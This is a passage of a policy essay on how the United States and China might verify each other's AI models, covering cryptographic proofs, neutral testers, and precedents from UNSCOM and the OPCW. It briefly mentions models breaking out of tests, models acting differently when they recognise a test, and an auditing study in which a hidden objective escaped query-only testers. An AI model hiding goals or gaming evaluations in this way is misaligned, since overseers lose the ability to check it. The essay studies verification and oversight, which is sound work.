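The zero-knowledge protocol for warheads needed neutrons, but an AI model is already a computation, so its owner can use mathematics alone to prove a statement about it without revealing anything else. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, runs the model on a question and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the model's answer. The tester can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation, and neither side has to trust a chip.

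In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, the auditor sees the test text, the commitment, a claimed score and the model's declared architecture, which is one of the things a rival would like to know. The weights and all the intermediate numbers stay hidden. The owner has to run the model on the test text and so sees it too. This method therefore protects the owner's secrets much better than the tester's.

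Producing a full proof still takes too much computation to be practical for frontier models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, say that it typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation being proved. They cite zkLLM, a system that needs about 15 minutes per proof for a model with up to 13 billion weights. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take more than ten days. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the same questions would take over two years for a trillion-weight model on the same equipment. Using more machines would shorten this, but long answers would take longer to prove.

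Anchuri and colleagues offer a cheaper method that checks only a small part of the computation. A neural network works in layers, and each number in a layer depends on numbers in the layer before:

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the number being checked, the aᵢ are the numbers that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights connecting them, and φ is a fixed function. The owner commits to all the numbers after running the model. The tester then picks one of the final numbers at random and checks it against the formula, then picks one of the numbers that fed into it and checks that, and so on back to the original question. If the owner secretly ran a different model, the numbers will almost certainly fail to fit the declared weights somewhere along the path. Checking single numbers at random would work less well, because the differences tend to appear only in the later layers.

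This cuts the time for producing a proof from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model with 7 billion weights, the check never missed a substitute that behaved very differently from the tested model. Several attempts to forge the numbers also failed. But the basic guarantee covers only such substitutes. A rival would be more worried about a copy of the tested model that had been given a little extra training to remove its refusals, and that copy would give the same answers to almost every ordinary question.

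The method that needs less computation also exposes part of the model. In a simple model with 100 layers of 20,000 numbers each, where every number depends on the whole layer before it, checking one path to confirm a single answer could reveal 2 million weights, or 16 million bits at 8 bits per weight. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero knowledge to hide the weights, and expect the method would still be much faster than today's full proofs.

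| Method | What the owner exposes | Can the tester hide its questions? | Whom or what they must trust | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The agreed result, and any code it can't black out | Yes | The chip's maker and the host | Under 5%, according to NVIDIA |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | Usually the architecture, plus the result | No | The mathematics | Typically 1,000 times or more |
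| Sampling-based proof | The result and some of the weights | No | That forging the numbers is hard | Milliseconds per proof in tests |

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a way to settle disputes when two computers run the same model and get different results, provided that at least one computer can be trusted. The computers repeatedly halve the disputed part of the calculation until they find the first step where they differ, and a referee then checks only that step. A trillion-step calculation would need about 40 halvings. This could work well with Cankaya's proposal, since each state would trust its own computer.

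### When somebody outside has to judge

Zero-knowledge proofs work for tests with a fixed marking scheme, because the grading is then part of the computation. But many weapons questions need an expert or even a laboratory to judge whether an answer would work. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that no method can, for every outside check, prove that a secret passed and still keep it hidden, even if both sides have much more computing time than the check needs.

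Their argument uses an enormous table filled at random with zeros and ones. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a laboratory test, and a zero means the molecule passes that test. The owner claims to know a molecule that passes every test, so its row is all zeros. Anyone can look up an entry, but only by naming the molecule.

A cheating owner could pick any row, pretend it was all zeros and send exactly the messages an honest owner would send if that row really were all zeros. The verifier can catch the cheat only by looking at that row in the real table. So any method that catches cheats must lead the verifier to the row, and the same method would also reveal an honest owner's secret. A table with 100 columns would have about 10³⁰ rows, far too many for the verifier to find the right one alone.

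In an AI test, the model's answer to a question about pathogens would take the place of the molecule, and a biologist would take the place of the laboratory. If the tester has to ask its own biologist whether the answer works, the biologist has to see it. The theorem rules out only a general method. A test that compares answers with a fixed key needs no biologist, so it can still use an ordinary zero-knowledge proof.

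Chiesa and colleagues also show a way around the problem. If the biologist digitally signs each judgement, the owner can prove to the tester that it holds valid signed judgements without showing the answers. The biologist still sees the answers, and both sides have to trust the biologist to judge honestly and keep the signing key safe. Two rival states would therefore still argue, but over the choice of biologist instead of the model.

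### Long and open-ended tasks

An enclave could use another AI model as the grader, so that nobody would have to read the answers. But graders make mistakes. If one wrongly marked 2% of harmless answers as forbidden help, a fully compliant model would receive about 20 false failures on 1,000 questions and have almost no chance of a clean record. If the two sides allowed up to 35 failures, a compliant model would nearly always pass, but so would most models that gave forbidden help on ten questions.

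People could correct the grader's mistakes by reading the answers it marked as forbidden, but those are the answers the model's owner least wants a rival to see. Opening ten answers of 10 kilobytes each would reveal 800,000 bits, 800 times as much as all the pass-or-fail results combined.

Long tasks are also awkward to run inside an enclave. For a test like AISI's on a simulated company network, the enclave would have to protect the network and the attacking tools as well as the model. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra's typical length would take about 185 hours and produce 12 bits. Two governments that saw only those 12 results would be unlikely to discover a set-up mistake like the one in the British test, and the owner of a model that failed would have no record to show that the test was unfair.

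They could first rehearse the whole test with an open-weight model and read every transcript, then fix the set-up and use it for the secret model. That would catch most broken tools and badly worded tasks. But a stronger model may find a route through the network that the open-weight model never tried, and somebody would have to read the record to decide whether the stronger model had broken the agreed limit.

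## Whether a neutral tester would avoid the problem

Somebody may have to read a model's answers to judge whether it broke an agreed limit, but a neutral tester could do this instead of the rival. A neutral tester is a state, international body or private organisation that tests models for both rivals and belongs to neither. It would examine American and Chinese models under the same rules and tell each government only whether the other was keeping the agreement.

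If a neutral party ran the tests, the rival would have no transcripts to train on and could not use test sessions to look for holes in the owner's networks. Both governments could give the tester secret questions without showing them to each other. If a model broke out of a test, as several did in 2026, investigators would trace the attack to a neutral laboratory instead of a rival's government computers. A neutral tester also eases a problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that a state can't commit to ignoring what it learns about a rival. A tester with no army and no AI industry would have much less use for the information.

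A neutral tester could also hold back details that a rival would see if it did the testing itself. Suppose one country submits five models, and each has a 10% chance of breaking a limit on forbidden abilities. If the tester reports only that at least one of the five failed, the rival's estimate that any given model failed rises from 10% to about 24% (0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9⁵)). The rival would learn which models failed if the tester reported on each one separately. The tester could instead name the failed models only to their owner and allow a month for repairs, although the rival might not want to wait a month to learn about a biological weapons risk.

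### Who could do the testing

Several existing proposals cover part of this work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training, with checks that rely on tracking chips. Wasil and colleagues cite two 2023 proposals, by Ho et al. and Trager et al., for international institutions that would monitor compliance or certify national regulators. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, suggests a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials and industry representatives. These plans mostly concern chips, standards or talks, and leave open who would test a closed model on behalf of both governments.

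Two private organisations already do this kind of testing for American developers. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, and Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive their users or testers. The table compares them with the other candidates.

| Candidate | Skill | Nationality and funding | Secure facilities | Access to closed models now |
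|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A government AI safety institute | Singaporean, public money | Defence laboratories, but no known site for a rival's weights | A small Google model, inside an enclave |
| Switzerland | Strong universities, but no government testing institute | Swiss, public money | A national supercomputer and a chemical defence laboratory | None publicly known |
| International inspectorate | It would have to recruit | Many nationalities, members' dues | None yet | None |
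| METR and Apollo Research | High | American and British, largely donations and grants | None known to withstand state spies | Unreleased American models, when developers invite them |
| Joint secretariat | Experts on loan from both sides | American and Chinese, shared costs | None yet | None |
| International network of government AI institutes | High, especially in Britain and the United States | Each member funds its own institute | Classified sites in some countries | Many American models, through individual members |

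Singapore seems a natural choice, because it deals closely with both powers and its institute has already tested a model whose weights it could not see. But in November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries, including Britain, in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. A Chinese spokesperson responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Singapore also depends on Washington for the chips it would need. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the November chip rule requires licences for shipments there, except for companies with American headquarters.

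Switzerland did not sign the declaration, and it hosted the American and Chinese delegations in 2024. The *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, from Bill Bishop's China newsletter Sinocism, suggests that the two governments hold quarterly talks there. Bishop drafted the proposal with an AI model and doubts that politics will allow it. But guarding either country's best model would require much more of Switzerland than hosting talks, and Swiss neutrality has failed before. The CIA secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG for decades, at first with West German intelligence, and rigged many of the cipher machines that the company sold to more than 100 governments. In 2020 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

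An international inspectorate would suit Beijing better than Washington. China wants the United Nations to lead on AI, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Trump opposes any global regulation of AI. There is some precedent for international inspectors in China. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the IAEA already inspects civil nuclear sites there alongside Chinese regulators. But Beijing chose which sites to offer, and it offered none from its weapons programme.

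The IAEA also shows how much influence powerful states can keep over a neutral body. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, but it can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

METR and Apollo have the most relevant experience but would be hard for Beijing to accept. Their staff live under American and British law, and some used to work for the American companies whose models they test. Current Chinese rules also give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory during development, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

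The international network of government institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, not including China. China's counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how it emerged. At that time, it did not seem to be set up to test models. Adding China would not make the network neutral, because the existing members are the United States and its allies or close partners, and they run their most important tests on American models.

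A joint secretariat staffed by American and Chinese officials would be balanced rather than neutral. Each government would trust its own officials, but the secretariat could easily become deadlocked. The commission that supervised New START made every decision by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note that, as of January 2023, Russia had not met for a session since October 2021.

The most plausible arrangement may be for Switzerland or Singapore to provide the building and for Washington and Beijing to approve every member of an international staff. Washington would still have to be convinced that any verdict on China could be reliable. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, rejected the comparison with Cold War agreements, saying "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," in an interview quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

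### How American spies used the inspections in Iraq

The best-known case of spies using a neutral inspectorate is the UN's inspection of Iraq after the Gulf War. In 1991 the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own. It borrowed many of its inspectors from governments, which kept paying them, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane to photograph Iraqi sites.

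Iraqi officials kept moving documents and equipment before inspectors arrived, so from about 1996 some inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to the people moving them. The United States, Britain and Israel helped interpret the recordings. But the Iraqi units that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so a conversation that revealed where a file was could also reveal where he was. In 1998 American intelligence took over much of the eavesdropping. Scott Ritter, an American who had led some of the toughest inspections, complained that UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, had lost control of the operation and saw little of the intelligence it produced.

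American agencies had also spied without telling UNSCOM. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that for three years the agencies had placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams to intercept Iraqi military communications, and had hidden the equipment in the system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. The Clinton administration acknowledged helping the inspectors gather intelligence but denied using them to undermine Saddam.

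The inspections had already ended by then. UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes, whose targets included the security forces that the inspectors had studied. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. The spying was only one reason, since Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM from the start and had now been bombed. Still, Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies, and the revelations made it much harder to argue for their return.

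The Security Council responded by replacing UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors worked under UN contracts. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. His teams entered Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States still invaded four months later, because its leaders trusted their own intelligence more than his results. A tester more independent of a government may also have less influence over it.

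A neutral AI tester could copy Blix's rules on contracts and intelligence, but it would struggle to avoid UNSCOM's dependence on others. Few people know how to get dangerous answers out of a frontier model, and most of them work for American or Chinese companies or for governments allied with one side. The chips would come from American firms. A government that lent software to the tester could hide something in it, as American agencies did with the camera system in Iraq.

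### How the chemical weapons inspectorate protects secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects states under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has stricter rules than UNSCOM had. States can classify the information they hand over, and staff may see it only if they need it for their work. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a special commission hears disputes about breaches. A state can also reject individual inspectors in advance. Five years would be long enough to protect most AI secrets if open-weight models match the frontier within months, but too short for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous.

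When OPCW inspectors send a sample away for analysis, at least two approved laboratories must examine it. Each laboratory keeps its approval by identifying unknown chemicals in regular tests. The OPCW also sends out control samples it has prepared itself, so that a laboratory can't easily tell which material came from the inspected site. Approved laboratories have included ones in the United States, Russia, China and Singapore, as well as Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland.

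Using two laboratories makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If a hostile state had an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each laboratory, it would have a 1% chance of controlling both, which it would need to fake matching results. But it could steal a secret from either one, and its chance of getting into at least one would be 19% (1 − 0.9²). An AI tester should therefore keep the weights in one place and divide up something less valuable, such as the grading. Two teams could grade the same answers separately, with known good and bad answers mixed in to check the graders.

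In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, outside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The men had parked a hire car at the hotel next door, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and on a suspected chemical attack in Syria. The Dutch expelled the officers and said the men had planned to go on to Spiez, which was analysing samples from the Skripal case. Russia denied that the men were spying.

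The day after the expulsions, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had confidential findings from the Spiez laboratory showing traces of BZ, a nerve-affecting agent that Western armies had once stocked. He suggested this cast doubt on the British account. The OPCW replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in one of its own control samples. Lavrov had used a real detail from a secret report to attack the verdict, and the OPCW had to explain part of its checking procedure to answer him. A government whose AI model had failed a test could use a leaked transcript to attack the result in the same way.

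Powerful members can also pressure an organisation's leaders. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, and member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The US government accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which might have led to inspections that weakened the case for war. An international labour tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful.

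The OPCW has nevertheless done work that the United States and Russia both accepted. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American. It could not do the same for undeclared weapons, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013. An AI tester would probably have the same difficulty with undeclared models.

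### What neutrality would leave unsolved

A neutral tester would be an exceptionally attractive target. Someone who broke into it might reach both countries' most dangerous models at once, and the attackers could include states that had never signed the agreement. How much this matters depends on what the tester holds. In the invented example in which a deal was worth 10 to the owner, it lost 15 by letting the rival query a safeguards-off model that could break into networks. Suppose that a neutral tester's verdict alone costs the owner 3, and that the rival has a chance q of breaking into the tester and seeing everything. The owner's expected loss is then

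3(1 − q) + 15q = 3 + 12q

which stays below 10 as long as q is under about 58%. If the tester holds the weights, whose loss would cost 60, the limit falls to about 12%. Neutrality could therefore rescue an agreement based on queries even if the tester's security was mediocre. An agreement that required handing over weights would need security that few organisations in the world are likely to have.

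The tester also has to find and report breaches reliably. In the same example, the owner kept the agreement only if its chance of being caught was at least 60%, and querying a version of the model with its safeguards off gave a 70% chance. If an inexperienced or intimidated neutral tester missed or concealed one in five of the breaches a rival would have found and reported, the chance would fall to 56%, and the owner would cheat. Choosing a neutral country can make this problem worse, because a country with no frontier AI industry has less of the expertise needed to test frontier models.

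An owner can deceive a neutral tester about which model it uses, just as it could deceive a rival. But a neutral tester may get more access, which would help it discover the deception. American companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, and both governments might let a Swiss evaluator stay for months even though they would refuse each other's officials. A long stay would make it harder to hide a second model. It would also create a small group of people who knew the methods of the leading laboratories in both countries, and each side would want to hire or bribe them. Banning evaluators from working for any AI developer for two years after they leave would make recruiting them much less worthwhile.

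A rival would learn something about the model's abilities even from an honest verdict, although reporting several models together would reduce this. A verdict may also fail to resolve the countries' disagreements. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying, because the Trump administration thought the deal was too weak. If a neutral tester passed every Chinese model, an American president who thought its tests too easy could likewise leave the agreement. If the tester failed one, Beijing could ask to see the evidence, and the tester would then have to choose between justifying its verdict and keeping dangerous answers secret.

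Neutral testers would be easier to trust if they could see less. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) for independent checks that don't expose weights, and objects to standards made in America. If the tests ran on protected hardware, a neutral body might only have to guard the machine and judge the few answers that the software couldn't. That would be much less work than testing the models by hand and would leave less for a spy to steal. Both governments would still have to agree on the questions, since having a Swiss official ask American questions would not make them neutral.

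### Smaller steps that need less trust

A neutral tester is some way off, so most people who know the American and Chinese governments recommend starting with something simpler. Matt Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safeguards separately. He thinks a strong binding agreement is probably out of reach for now. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical practices and would exclude access to American models from negotiations.

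The easiest step would be to compare test methods, which Bessent has said he expects the two sides to do. Sheehan told a panel reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that they could discuss how to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test. They could also compare ways of keeping a model inside its test environment. On the same panel, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested beginning with "selective sharing", including discussions of incidents already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data they need.

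Sharing test methods could help a developer train its model for the test, and could also let one side slip a weakness into the methods. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had put a back door into a public standard for generating the random numbers used in encryption, and the American standards agency, NIST, withdrew its recommendation. NIST had earlier chosen its main encryption standard through an open competition in which experts around the world tried to break every entry. The winning design was Belgian and is still used almost everywhere. Rivals who want to trust a test would do well to publish the method and invite outsiders to find its faults, while each side keeps its own questions secret.

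Both countries could then test the same open-weight model separately and compare results. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried something similar on Meta's Llama 3.1, although they tested general knowledge and languages rather than weapons. Even two equally competent teams could get different scores by chance. If each gave a model 200 comparable tasks and it succeeded at about half, their scores could differ by nearly 10 percentage points. With 2,000 tasks, chance would explain a gap of only about 3 points, so a larger one would suggest that the teams were prompting or grading differently.

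The Chinese government might struggle to do its half of this work. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China has no central body like the American testing office, and that several ministries and agencies share the supervision of AI. A version of the commentary in Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that some Chinese agencies lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that have no power to make companies open their models. The American office is short of money, whether its budget is $10 million a year or the $15 million that Lee and Hedlin report. Parallel tests of an open-weight model would at least give both countries' testers practice, and the experts at private institutes could take part without any company's consent.

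A joint trial could also measure how well the testers detect hidden behaviour. Each side would secretly train small open-weight models to do something harmless but forbidden by the trial's rules, such as giving instructions for making an imaginary substance. The other side would then try to find the planted behaviour. If testers found it in 14 of 20 models, their observed detection rate would be 70%, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Testing a hundred models would narrow this range to about 61% to 79%, just enough to show that the testers could meet the 60% needed in the invented example.

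In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that two governments should use a harmless model to find out how well query-only testing works before they rely on it in a treaty.

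None of these steps would show what an unreleased model in either country can do. They could produce agreed methods and people on both sides who know how their counterparts work. Panda and McKeon warn that good technical work may still fail when diplomats have to turn it into an agreement and a lasting institution. This is a reason for the exchange they propose between verification experts, who could discover early which terms mean different things to each side. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals, because it can carry less risk of spreading dangerous abilities or sensitive information.

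Shih and colleagues' paper, published through the Safe AI Forum on November 24, 2026, is a small example of such an exchange, since its twelve authors include both Chinese and Western scholars. It covers three approaches to verification: oversight, cryptographic proofs and infrastructure checks. A neutral tester would most naturally count as oversight. Cryptographic proofs could limit what the tester's staff had to see, and checks on chips and data centres could help reveal models that nobody had submitted. According to the paper, more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry are needed before the two countries can identify practical arrangements that both would accept. It also presents the work partly as preparation for more capable AI systems, which may require more ambitious measures.

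Expert exchanges also need political protection. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China suspended several unrelated dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Accusations of spying can do similar damage. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear scientists worked together on securing and monitoring nuclear material, but the exchange ended around the time a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. An AI exchange limited to published methods and open-weight models would be easier to defend against accusations of spying.
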